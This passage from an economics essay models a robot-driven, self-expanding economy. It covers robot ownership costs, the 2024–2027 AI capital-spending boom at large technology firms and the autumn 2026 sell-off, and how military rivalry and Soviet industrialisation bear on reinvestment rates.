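A self-expanding robot economy would depend less on such a bubble. In Binder's simple case, a seed of 0.1 percent of output eventually takes over the economy, whatever most investors believe. Optimism would mainly affect how soon this happened.

### What does an hour of robot work cost?

Binder's $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks by replacing $30-an-hour labour day and night, but only early buyers would profit this much. Other companies could buy the same robot and charge a little less, and they would keep undercutting one another until an hour of robot work sold for roughly what it cost to provide.

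That cost is mostly the cost of owning the robot. The owner gives up the return that the money could have earned elsewhere, and a year later has a more worn robot that would also be cheaper to replace. The yearly cost is therefore

price × (r + depreciation + expected fall in price)

With a return of 0.6, depreciation of 0.1 and robot prices falling at a rate of 0.4 a year, a $30,000 robot costs its owner this much:

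| | Per year | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Return given up | $18,000 | $2.05 |
| Wear | $3,000 | $0.34 |
| Fall in robot prices | $12,000 | $1.37 |
| Total | $33,000 | $3.77 |

Electricity might add ten cents an hour, since Binder assumes a robot uses about one kilowatt. Computing would cost extra. If robot prices were constant and the money could earn only 5 percent elsewhere, the same robot would cost about 50 cents an hour. High returns and rapid progress therefore make robots considerably more expensive to use than one would expect from their price, though still far cheaper than an American worker.

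At a price of about $3.80 an hour, the robot's owner earns a 60 percent return, the same as on any other machine. The robot no longer pays for itself in six weeks, and most of the saving has gone to customers.

### When is it better to wait for cheaper robots?

A company that waits a year to buy a robot avoids a year of ownership costs but keeps paying the workers the robot would replace. It should therefore buy now if those workers cost more than owning the robot. For the $30,000 robot, each week of waiting saves about $630 in ownership costs but adds about $5,000 in wages. Waiting would make sense only if the price were falling fast enough to halve every month.

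The decision is closer for expensive robots, and for work that is cheap or lasts only part of the day:

| Robot price | Hours worked a year | Hourly wage replaced | Wages saved a year | Cost of owning for a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 8,760 | $30 | $263,000 | $33,000 | Buy |
| $200,000 | 8,760 | $30 | $263,000 | $220,000 | Buy |
| $300,000 | 8,760 | $30 | $263,000 | $330,000 | Wait |
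| $100,000 | 2,000 | $30 | $60,000 | $110,000 | Wait |
| $30,000 | 8,760 | $3 | $26,000 | $33,000 | Wait |

Robots would therefore spread first in rich countries and in places that can use them all night. The waits elsewhere would be fairly short. With prices falling at a rate of 0.4 a year, the company that faces a price of $300,000 should buy after about seven months, and the company that needs a robot for only one shift should buy after about a year and a half. Both would wait longer if robots elsewhere pushed down wages in the meantime.

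The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti use a similar rule in their 2026 work on automation. A company switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same. They calculate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people in every sector they studied. Better machines raised productivity mostly because companies used them for more tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

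Waiting can also slow the fall in prices that companies are waiting for, because robots get cheaper partly as factories make more of them and learn to do it at lower cost. If every company waited, makers would sell few robots and the price would hardly move. Early buyers would pay more while helping to lower the price for later ones, so companies might buy too few robots at first, even if each chose sensibly.

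During a shortage, robots could sell for far more than they cost to make. Suppose a buyer expects robots to sell for $30,000 again in a year and wages to stay at $30 an hour until then. The buyer could pay about $200,000 for a robot today and still earn a 60 percent return. Most of the early profit would then go to robot makers instead of their customers, which would give the makers the money and the motive to build more factories.

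### How close are robots to these prices?

In Part 1, Binder put the current cost of a humanoid robot in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At a decline rate of 0.4 a year, a $200,000 robot would reach $30,000 in a little under five years. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized robot for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly wants to sell its full-sized Optimus for $20,000. *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) describes Optimus as in early production.

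A robot can be cheap to buy and still cost more per task than a human worker. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), existing robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

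This is a serious objection to any forecast that robots will soon be cheap, but it matters less for an economy that is already fully automated. Binder points out that factory robots have been expensive to use because engineers had to program every movement. An AI that could do any human job would remove most of that cost. The 40-year forecast also assumes that prices will fall no faster than they did when people designed and built the robots. If robots did this work themselves, their price could fall much faster.

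The number of robots would also have to grow from almost nothing. Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. Growing from 5,500 to 20 million in four years would mean doubling every four months. Unitree sold at most about 130 humanoids in the previous two years, so a new product can grow at least that fast for a while. But Epoch AI found that established types of robot took 10 to 16 months to double, and thought the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Binder's numbers are therefore ambitious for the first few years, unless robot makers get a large share of the scarce machine tools. They might well get it, because robots are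 such a small part of the economy's capital that even very rapid growth would leave most of the tools for other industries.

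## What does the AI investment boom show about how profits are used?

The largest technology companies already face a choice similar to the one the owner of a self-copying factory would face. They earn far more than they need to replace worn-out equipment, and they can spend the rest on data centres, chips and robots or return it to shareholders. They expect AI to make further investment very profitable, and since 2024 they have increasingly chosen to invest.

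The table shows their capital spending in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

The 2026 forecasts for the first four companies come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and the other figures come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Microsoft's and Oracle's figures for 2024 and 2025 cover fiscal years ending in June and May, respectively. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's budget, for example, also pays for satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

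By the end of October 2026, none of the companies had given a figure for their 2027 spending. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figures from signed contracts, leases and the companies' statements about future capacity.

By one calculation, the five companies' spending was 0.8 percent of American output in 2024 and is forecast to reach 2.4 percent in 2026. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies also build abroad.

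### From buybacks to data centres

Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows the change most clearly. In 2024, it gave shareholders more than half of its operating cash flow (the cash a business brings in before it pays for buildings and equipment), mostly by buying back its own shares. In the first half of 2026, it gave them 6 percent.

| | Capital spending, share of operating cash flow | Buybacks and dividends, share of operating cash flow | Net investment, share of operating profit |
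|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32% | 60% | 24% |
| 2024 | 42% | 56% | 33% |
| 2025 | 56% | 34% | 54% |
| First half of 2026 | 95% | 6% | 83% |

The yearly rows come from *Alphabet Inc* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, and the last row comes from the half-year accounts of Alphabet (2026). Buybacks fell from $62 billion in 2024 to $46 billion in 2025 and then stopped. The much smaller dividend rose slightly.

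The last column, which is the closest to the reinvestment rate, s, shows capital spending minus depreciation as a share of operating profit before tax. By this measure, Alphabet's reinvestment rate rose from a third to more than four-fifths in under two years.

Alphabet's capital spending reached 121 percent of its operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Cash flow fell partly for temporary reasons, such as a growing stock of AI chips that Alphabet plans to sell, so the quarter looks worse than the underlying business.

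Amazon spent 125 percent of its operating cash flow on property and equipment in the twelve months to September 2026, up from 89 percent a year earlier, based on figures in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Meta spent $2.1 billion more than it brought in during the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Microsoft was the only one of the four largest spenders with cash left over. Together, the four had $62 billion left after a year of capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

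Net investment is high partly because the equipment is new. Alphabet writes off servers over six years, so most of the depreciation on its 2026 purchases will come later. If it kept spending $200 billion every year, annual depreciation would eventually equal that amount, and all of the spending would go on replacement. To keep its reinvestment rate high, Alphabet would have to keep increasing its spending.

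### Borrowed money and new shares

Alphabet raised about $85 billion from bonds and other debt in the first nine months of 2026 and $62 billion from new shares, including preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones. Its operating cash flow of $127 billion nearly covered its capital spending of $132 billion over the same period, so much of the new money went to other uses. In the first half of the year, Alphabet spent $34 billion on acquisitions and $22 billion on stakes in private companies, and added to its cash. It also planned to use the proceeds of some later share sales to pay the taxes on its employees' stock.

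AI developers need outside money too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with an offering of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Some of the money investors put into AI developers ends up with the companies in the table. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on the computing capacity it has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. If investors lost interest in AI developers, Amazon could lose customers just as its own financing became more expensive.

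### Does the whole economy reinvest more?

A company can reinvest nearly all its profits without increasing the country's total saving. When Alphabet bought back $62 billion of its shares in 2024, the sellers probably put most of the money into other investments. Alphabet has since stopped its buybacks, but its shareholders can still sell shares to someone else when they want to buy a house or a car. Halting buybacks raises the economy's reinvestment rate only if someone consumes less as a result.

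If the economy is already near full capacity, the resources for extra data centres have to come from lower consumption, less investment elsewhere, or imports. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that American companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk in late 2025 without AI. AI may have drawn money and builders away from other projects, but other investment could also have been weak for unrelated reasons.

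The AI investment boom shows that managers who expect high returns will quickly stop paying out profits. This supports Binder's view that today's low investment rate partly reflects a lack of attractive projects. It doesn't show how much consumption shareholders would give up if companies across the economy tried to do the same.

### Founders with most of the votes

At some companies, shareholders who would prefer a dividend can't insist on one. Alphabet, for example, has three classes of common stock. Class B shares carry ten votes each, class A one, and class C none. In mid-2026 there were 835 million class B shares, 5.9 billion class A and 5.5 billion class C, so class B made up 7 percent of the common stock but had 59 percent of the votes. Most class B shares belong to the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

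In June 2026, a proposal to give all Alphabet shares equal votes won 31 percent support. If all class B shareholders voted against it, at least three-quarters of the other votes were in favour. Alphabet can also raise money by selling class C shares without reducing the founders' control.

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's costs rose by 68 percent and its operating profit fell by 37 percent (Meta, 2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that billions of dollars in legal settlements also contributed to these results. After results like these, investors might have pushed a chief executive without voting control to cut spending.

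Founder control isn't necessary for a boom, though. Amazon and Microsoft have only ordinary shares with one vote each, yet Amazon spends more than any other company in the table. So far most investors seem to have accepted the spending. Control would matter more if investors turned against it, because controlling founders could keep building for as long as they had cash or could borrow. They could also hold back investment that other shareholders wanted.

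### What would justify this much investment?

Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what managers believe about AI. In their model, the most profitable amount of equipment is proportional to productivity, so companies that want three times as much equipment must think that productivity in the AI sector has tripled. Otherwise, they would lose money on the extra equipment.

They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. In 2022, before the boom, the five companies invested $155 billion, which would have been just enough to maintain equipment worth $620 billion. Suppose that they now want m times as much. Three-quarters of the old equipment survives the first year, so they must buy 620 × (m − 0.75) to reach their target. In each of the next three years, they have to replace 620 × 0.25m. The total has to match their actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027,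 which is $2,452 billion:

620 × (1.75m − 0.75) = 2,452

The solution is m = 2.7, so the spending makes sense only if AI-sector productivity has risen about 2.7-fold.

The estimate for 2027 accounts for 44 percent of that spending, but the result is not very sensitive to it. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect for 2026, m would be 2.4. If it fell back to its 2025 level, m would still be 2.0.

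The AI sector was only about 3 percent of the economy before the boom, so even a 2.7-fold jump adds only about 5 percent to total output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that there is a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
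| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the size of the jump comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50 percent chance because it is the most uncertain, so the table illustrates what could happen, not what investors expect. For the years after 2030, they instead use share prices, which, if right, imply a 4 percent chance of a jump each year and long-run growth of about 7 percent.

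They call the last row of the table the "singularity", but its growth is slow for a self-expanding robot economy. It gains 58 percent over seven years, or about 7 percent a year. With a return of 0.6 and an η of 1.5, the Ramsey model gives growth of 0.39 a year, which would produce the same gain in 14 months.

Wachter and Wachter stress that managers could be wrong. In the late 1990s, companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Competition could also cause overinvestment, because each company may be building for a share of the market that they can't all win. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation assuming that each company expects to be the only survivor. Each company must still expect a large jump, ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

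The method can't measure how much owners are willing to save, because in the model, investors around the world will supply any amount of money at a fixed return. It measures only how many good projects managers see. In a self-expanding robot economy, the harder question would be how to finance projects, because there would be plenty of them.

### When a boom outlives its optimism

Caballero's model can settle at either a low or a high level of AI capital. In the model, a boom can be worthwhile for the economy even if investors were too optimistic. Companies invest more when the stock market values their equipment at more than it would cost to replace.

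For the capital to last, somebody must still want to own it after share prices fall. Caballero assumes that owners enjoy being wealthy, so richer owners will accept a lower return. Once wealth has stopped changing, they require a return of

ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is their wealth and θ measures how much they value it.

Suppose ρ is 5 percent and owners at first require a return of 4 percent. If AI capital earns only 3 percent, nobody who values it correctly will build more. If the same owners were four times as rich, they would require only 2.5 percent and would be happy to keep the capital. Their decision changes when they are about 2.7 times as rich as at the start, because they then require exactly 3 percent.

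Now suppose that investors mistakenly expect AI capital to earn much more than 3 percent. They bid up share prices, cut their own consumption and pay for a building boom. Over time, disappointing results correct their beliefs and share prices fall. If wealth at the corrected prices is three times its original level, owners require about 2.9 percent, so they keep replacing the machines as they wear out. If it has only doubled, they require 3.3 percent, and they let the capital run down until the economy is back where it began. (Caballero's full model also counts expected future growth, which can move the tipping point.)

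Investors who bought at peak prices lose money even if the boom succeeds. Wages rise because companies also build more of the ordinary equipment that people use, although workers receive a smaller share of income.

AI hardware is a difficult case for this theory because it doesn't last long. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and isn't replaced, less than half its value is left after three years. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment. The rest went on data centres, parts of which can last up to 40 years. A long pause in investment would therefore leave buildings and power connections but few useful chips.

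### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Technology shares fell in October 2026 as investors began to worry about how companies would pay for their AI investment. On 22 October, the Nasdaq Composite had its steepest one-day fall since June (EconoTimes, *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision*, 2026). A week later, Alphabet's shares lost 12.6 percent in a day after it reported spending more than its operations brought in (EconoTimes, *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow*, 2026). Amazon's shares also dropped after its results. On 5 November, the Nasdaq fell another 5.5 percent (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026).

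Customers were still buying cloud services. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled in a year, and Amazon's cloud business was growing by 39 percent. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who described a "how do we pay for it" problem. Investors were also disappointed by slower growth in Google Search, whose profits help to pay for the data centres.

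When a company sells shares to buy equipment, a lower share price makes that equipment more expensive for existing owners. In June, Alphabet sold class A shares at about $355, so it needed to sell 28 million to raise $10 billion. At the closing price of $284 on 29 October, it would have needed to sell 35 million, a quarter more. The money would buy the same number of new chips, but existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company.

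The sell-off had little visible effect on spending plans at first. By 30 October, Meta had raised the bottom of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast by the same amount, but only because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Alphabet would find it hard to stop spending quickly, because it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, about five times its yearly operating cash flow.

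Smaller companies with no search engine or online shop to fund them are more exposed, because they have to stop building if lenders and shareholders refuse to give them more money. Anthropic still went public two weeks after the November fall, so some investors were still willing to put money into AI. But the episode shows how falling share prices could slow a robot economy in its early years, when its owners would still need outsiders' money. Once robot factories earned enough to pay for their own expansion, share prices would matter much less.

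### People are still customers and workers

About half of Alphabet's revenue comes from Search, where companies pay to advertise to people with money to spend. If wages collapsed, as in Citrini's scenario, the profits that pay for data centres would shrink. The boom therefore can't show whether owners would keep investing in an economy where most people had no wages.

People also do much of the work behind a data centre. On Patel's podcast, Trammell and Imas discussed a way to measure this, called the network-adjusted capital share. Economists usually calculate capital's share of income for a single company or industry, whereas the network-adjusted share covers income throughout the supply chain.

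Suppose a computer sells for $1,000. The company that assembles it pays $100 in wages, keeps $200 for its owners and spends $700 on parts. In assembly alone, capital receives two-thirds of the income. But if half of the $700 ends up as wages further up the supply chain, workers receive $450 altogether, and capital's share is 55 percent.

Imas said that some things had already been completely automated, but Trammell replied that nothing has been in this sense. He put the network-adjusted capital share for American computers and electronics at about 50 percent and said it had been very stable. In a self-expanding robot economy, that share would approach 100 percent for everything needed to make more machines, if the owners of land and minerals count as owners of capital.

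A capital share of 50 percent is still far too low for self-expansion. In the textbook growth model, doubling the capital in such an industry without adding workers would raise output by 41 percent, compared with 26 percent in an economy where capital earns a third of income. Returns would still diminish quickly. After ten doublings, each unit of capital would produce only about 3 percent as much as it did at the start.

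One weakness of the measure is that it counts income instead of work. A chip designer with few competitors can charge high prices, which raises capital's share even if no machine has replaced anybody. A supply chain could pay 95 percent of its income to capital and still stop if a few essential technicians stayed home.

A more direct test would be to count all the hours of human work that go into each new data centre, including those in mines, chip factories and power stations. If companies built more data centres every year while the total hours fell, capital would be getting closer to reproducing itself.

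## Would states and military rivalry raise or lower reinvestment?

Private owners who reinvest less than their rivals end up with a smaller share of the wealth, but they can still be very rich. A state that falls behind could lose a war, and Binder expects this danger to keep reinvestment high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he imagines two countries of equal size whose machines return 80 percent a year. One reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8, while the other reinvests half and grows at 0.4. The first produces about twice as much as its rival after two years and seven times as much after five.

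Every country would have to consume something, but even a smaller difference in saving would leave the country that saved less behind. After two years, a country that reinvested 80 percent would be 1.6 times as large as one that reinvested half, and after five years it would be 3.3 times as large.

Rivalry forces both countries to reinvest nearly everything only if they start roughly level, output brings military power, they cannot agree on a slower pace, and the country falling behind does not attack while it still has a chance.

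### Would rivals start level?

The pressure to reinvest is greatest between near equals. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. With a return of 0.8, a country four times as large as its rival could reinvest only half its output, and the rival would still need three and a half years to catch up if it reinvested everything. A country with a large lead could therefore consume much of its output, at least for a while.

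A small lead would matter much more if larger economies also grew faster, for example because they could afford more research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) models this with a formula in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k sets the speed. Suppose one country starts with 55 percent of world output and saves at the same rate as the rest of the world. By the time its output has grown 36-fold, the rest of the world's has grown only fivefold, and the leader produces 90 percent of the total.

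The formula treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise the American share above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

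Davidson, who wrote the Forethought piece *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, finds it a fairly convincing objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would earn a lot by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, but the robots would then be in Germany. To stay ahead, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. One commenter on the LessWrong version expects less copying, because human employees would no longer know the secrets that spies want. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

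A lead might also be temporary. Suppose that land and energy limit each of Binder's two countries to growing a thousandfold. The one that reinvests everything reaches this limit in just under nine years, and the other in about seventeen. They then end up equal again, but the lead could become permanent if the faster country uses the years in between to conquer its rival or seize resources that neither owned. Forethought suggests that those resources could be in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

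### Does output bring power?

Binder argues that a country with an automated economy could produce more weapons than its rivals, from artillery shells to drones, and would need few soldiers to use them. Even with a small population, it could then field more firepower than a populous country without robots.

*Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (Harrison, 2016) compares the great powers using an index of six indicators: total population, urban population, military personnel, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. The first three are counts of people. If robots did the work and the fighting, those three would be poor measures of a country's strength, and industrial output would matter more than it did in 1940.

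A country still has to direct its output to the war. Between 1940 and 1942, Soviet national income fell by 43 percent while the American, British and German economies grew, according to Harrison. But the military share of Soviet national income rose from 11 percent to 40 percent over the same period, according to official Soviet figures. If those figures are roughly right, the armed forces received about twice as much from a much smaller economy. A country willing to devote a larger share of its income to war can partly make up for being poorer, but not for being seven times poorer.

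Nuclear weapons weaken the link further. A country whose missiles could survive an attack can deter a much larger rival, because the rival gains nothing from its extra factories if it loses its cities. The deterrent might fail if the larger economy learned to find submarines or shoot down missiles. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's output could be worth 30 years of technological progress, enough for military dominance. Such a lead would make rivalry dangerous even between nuclear powers, but it depends on research speeding up along with production.

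### Could rivals agree to grow more slowly?

Binder doubts that governments could stop the robots from being built. If one American state banned them, he argues, investors would build in a neighboring state. If America and China both stopped building them, they would have to stop every other country too, and the temptation to build them would never go away.

His argument is stronger against a ban than against a limit. If the large powers allow no growth, a country with 1 percent of their output that ignores the ban and reinvests everything at a return of 0.8 catches up in less than six years. If the large powers instead agree to reinvest half their output, the same country needs eleven and a half years, which gives them much longer to notice and respond. Their citizens would also have more to consume every year, so the powers would be less tempted to leave the agreement.

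Cheating by a large power would be more urgent. If two equal countries promised to reinvest half and one secretly reinvested 70 percent, its economy would be 17 percent larger than the other's after a year and more than twice as large after five. Inspectors would therefore have to catch it within a year or two. They might well succeed, because the cheat would need many extra mines, power stations and factories, which satellites can photograph. Better production methods would raise growth just as effectively and be much harder to see.

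A bloc of countries might have its own reason for restraint. If 51 of 100 equal partners could cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Forethought considers whether fear of this would prevent the first split. It might not, because a shared ideology or a strong government could hold the 51 together.

### Would the country that is falling behind attack first?

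Forethought's analysis sets aside military intervention, which may be the weakest point in the case for all-out reinvestment. If each of Binder's two countries would win a war with a probability equal to its share of their combined output, the country that reinvests half has a 50 percent chance of winning at the start, 31 percent after two years and 12 percent after five. If it expects the faster-growing country to use its strength eventually, its best time to fight is at the start.

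The leader could promise never to attack, but it would have little reason to keep its word once it was seven times as strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A leader that took it seriously might grow more slowly to reassure its rival, or build enough weapons early to make an attack by the rival hopeless. In either case it would reinvest less than Binder's example suggests.

### Weapons or factories?

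Military demand can both lower and raise reinvestment. Output that goes into tanks can't go into new factories, and tanks produce nothing. But a government that fears an attack may cut its citizens' consumption, and it can put some of what it saves into factories.

A country that consumes half its output and reinvests the other half at a return of 0.6 grows at 0.30 a year. If it shifts 10 percent of output from investment to weapons, growth falls to 0.24. If the 10 percent comes from consumption instead, growth stays at 0.30. To grow faster than before, the country has to cut consumption by more than it spends on weapons.

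The table compares a frightened country that does this with a relaxed one whose weapons spending comes out of investment. Both start with output set to 1 and earn a return of 0.6.

| | Frightened country | Relaxed country |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption, weapons and reinvestment | 10%, 20%, 70% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| Growth rate per year | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Output after five years | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| Yearly spending on weapons after five years | 1.63 | 0.33 |
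| All weapons built in five years | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Consumption in the first year | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |
| Consumption after five years | 0.8 | 1.7 |

After five years, the frightened country has 2.5 times the output of the relaxed one and spends five times as much on weapons. But its citizens at first consume only a fifth as much as those in the relaxed country, and they take nine years to catch up.

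The frightened country could end up with even more weapons if it built factories first. A million dollars of machinery can make $600,000 worth of weapons a year, so it takes 20 months to produce as many as the same money would buy immediately. If war is more than 20 months away, the country will have more weapons when it starts if it builds the machinery first. At a return of 5 percent, the wait would be 20 years, so a government today would rarely delay rearmament for this reason. The logic resembles the turnpike theorem, with weapons as the goods that the planner wants at the end.

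Suppose a government sets aside a group of factories that can make either weapons or more factories, and expects a war in five years. The best plan is to make only factories for the first three years and four months, then only weapons. The table measures weapons in years of the group's original output.

| Plan | Weapons after three years | Weapons after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Only weapons | 3.0 | 5.0 |
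| Half weapons, half factories | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Factories first, then weapons | 0 | 12.3 |

If the enemy attacks after three years, the government that built factories first has no weapons. But it could make them six times as fast as one that had built only weapons, and would catch up within seven months if its factories survived. Countries protected by oceans or nuclear weapons can take that risk more easily than countries with a hostile army on their border. A rival that could destroy the factories in the first week would make the strategy worthless.

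Fear of attack raises reinvestment most when the danger is serious but several years away. If governments expect an attack at any moment, they will build weapons immediately, and growth will slow.

### Soviet industrialisation

The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a state that forced up investment because it feared its rivals. Lenin and Stalin wanted to overtake the advanced countries in production and military power, and Harrison notes that they cared far more about these goals than about the wellbeing of individuals.

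The economist Grigory Feldman supplied the theory. In his model, one part of industry makes machines and the other makes consumer goods, and planners choose what share of the new machines goes back into machine-making. Suppose that machine-making equipment produces half its own value in new machines every year and never wears out. If 7 percent of the new machines stay in the machine industry, that industry grows by 3.5 percent a year, and if 23 percent stay, it grows by 11.5 percent. Under the 23 percent plan, consumer industries receive fewer machines at first, but after less than two and a half years they receive more than they would have under the 7 percent plan, because the country is making more machines in total.

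These two percentages come from Allen, in *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, who estimates that the share rose from 7 percent in the 1920s to 23 percent in the mid-1930s. He built a simulation of the Soviet economy to find out how much this mattered. Output in 1928 was 201 billion rubles at 1937 prices. The results for 1939 were these:

| Simulated policy | Output in 1939 |
|---|---|
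| 7% of new machines stay in the machine industry, firms hire only when it is profitable | 241 |
| 23% stay, firms hire only when it is profitable | 290 |
| 23% stay, firms hire to meet output targets even at a loss | 348 |
| The same, with collectivised farms | 365 |
| Actual output | 345 |

Putting more machines into heavy industry raised output by 21 percent, and hiring workers who would otherwise have been idle on farms raised it by another 20 percent. Forcing peasants onto collective farms added only 5 percent and caused what Allen calls a human catastrophe.

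Allen also finds that consumption per person rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s. But the food supply first fell from about 2,500 calories per person a day in the late 1920s to 2,022 in 1932, and a famine followed. Real wages fell in most urban jobs, and most of the gain in consumption went to peasants who moved to the cities, where even a falling wage bought more than they had consumed in their villages.

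Harrison's longer comparison is less favourable. Household consumption fell from four-fifths of national spending in 1913 to just over half in 1940. Output per person rose by half over the same period, so consumption per person was about the same in 1940 as in 1913. Most of the growth went to investment, government and the armed forces.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, compare Stalin's economy with a projection of the tsarist one. They find that Soviet citizens lost the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940. Of this loss, 14 percentage points arose because the country had less capital in 1928 than the projection assumes, not because of Stalin's policies. People born in 1940 gained the equivalent of 16.5 percent of lifetime consumption. These figures leave out the harm done by political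 repression.

Productivity is the main point of disagreement with Allen. According to Cheremukhin and colleagues, it fell by 19 percent in farming between 1928 and 1932, and by 33 percent in the rest of the economy between 1928 and 1933. The state had deported many of its best farmers, purged its engineers and filled its factories with untrained workers. In Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, one of the researchers calls the policy "brutally effective" at moving workers to factories but says it only slightly outperformed the tsarist trend. Robots would not need to be moved from villages or trained for years, so much of this loss might not recur, though a state could still purge the people who ran the machines.

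Soviet rearmament partly followed the rule of building factories first. Davies and Harrison (2000), in *Defence outlays and defence industry in the 1930s*, report that the number of defence plants and research facilities rose from 45 at the end of the 1920s to 183 in December 1936. The number grew only to 218 by 1939, but the supply of weapons nearly trebled between 1937 and 1940. The two phases overlapped, because weapons supply had also quadrupled between 1930 and 1932, when many of the plants were still new. Over the whole decade weapons supply rose at least 20-fold, while national output only doubled between 1928 and 1940.

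### Why Soviet growth slowed

For several decades, the Soviet Union grew by giving machines to people who had none. Allen argues that it ran out of such people around 1970. On the main shift in Soviet factories, 1 percent of jobs were unfilled in 1960, 5 percent in 1970 and 12 percent in 1985. A director at the state planning agency reported in the 1970s that 10 to 12 percent of new equipment stood idle because nobody was available to operate it.

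The effect was severe because Soviet machines seemed to be poor substitutes for workers. The economist Martin Weitzman estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.4, where 1 is the value in the textbook growth model and 0 means that every machine needs a fixed number of workers. If capital earns a third of income to begin with, and the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital stock repeatedly has these effects on output:

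| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 1 | +26% | +26% | +26% |
| Elasticity of 0.4 | +18% | +7% | +3% |

A government that kept investing heavily would get almost nothing for it by the third doubling. Robots would remove this limit entirely.

But Allen does not think Soviet factories were technically so inflexible. He blames much of the slowdown on bad investment. From the 1960s, planners spent huge sums refitting old factories instead of building new ones, and developing oil fields and mines in Siberia. The recorded capital stock grew quickly, but output did not. He compares this to the United States modernising the old steel and car plants of the Midwest and supplying them from northern Canada, rather than closing them and importing cars.

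The arms race also took scientists and engineers away from civilian industry. Slower productivity growth accounts for half of the fall in the growth of output per person, and Allen treats this half as the most that military research could have caused. In a robot economy, the number of AI researchers could grow, so weapons research would draw fewer researchers away from civilian work, although the two would still compete for computers.

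Harrison, in *Trends in Soviet Labour Productivity, 1928–1985*, argues instead that Soviet growth was fast after the Second World War because the country was recovering from enormous damage, and that it slowed as the recovery ended. He finds no clear evidence that the trend worsened before the 1970s. If he is right, the rapid growth of the 1950s is weaker evidence of what high investment can achieve than Soviet planners believed.

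Bad investment is the only one of these causes that robots would not affect. A planner could still order a thousand useless factories, and at high growth rates that mistake would use up resources that could otherwise have doubled within two years.

### America at war and China at peace

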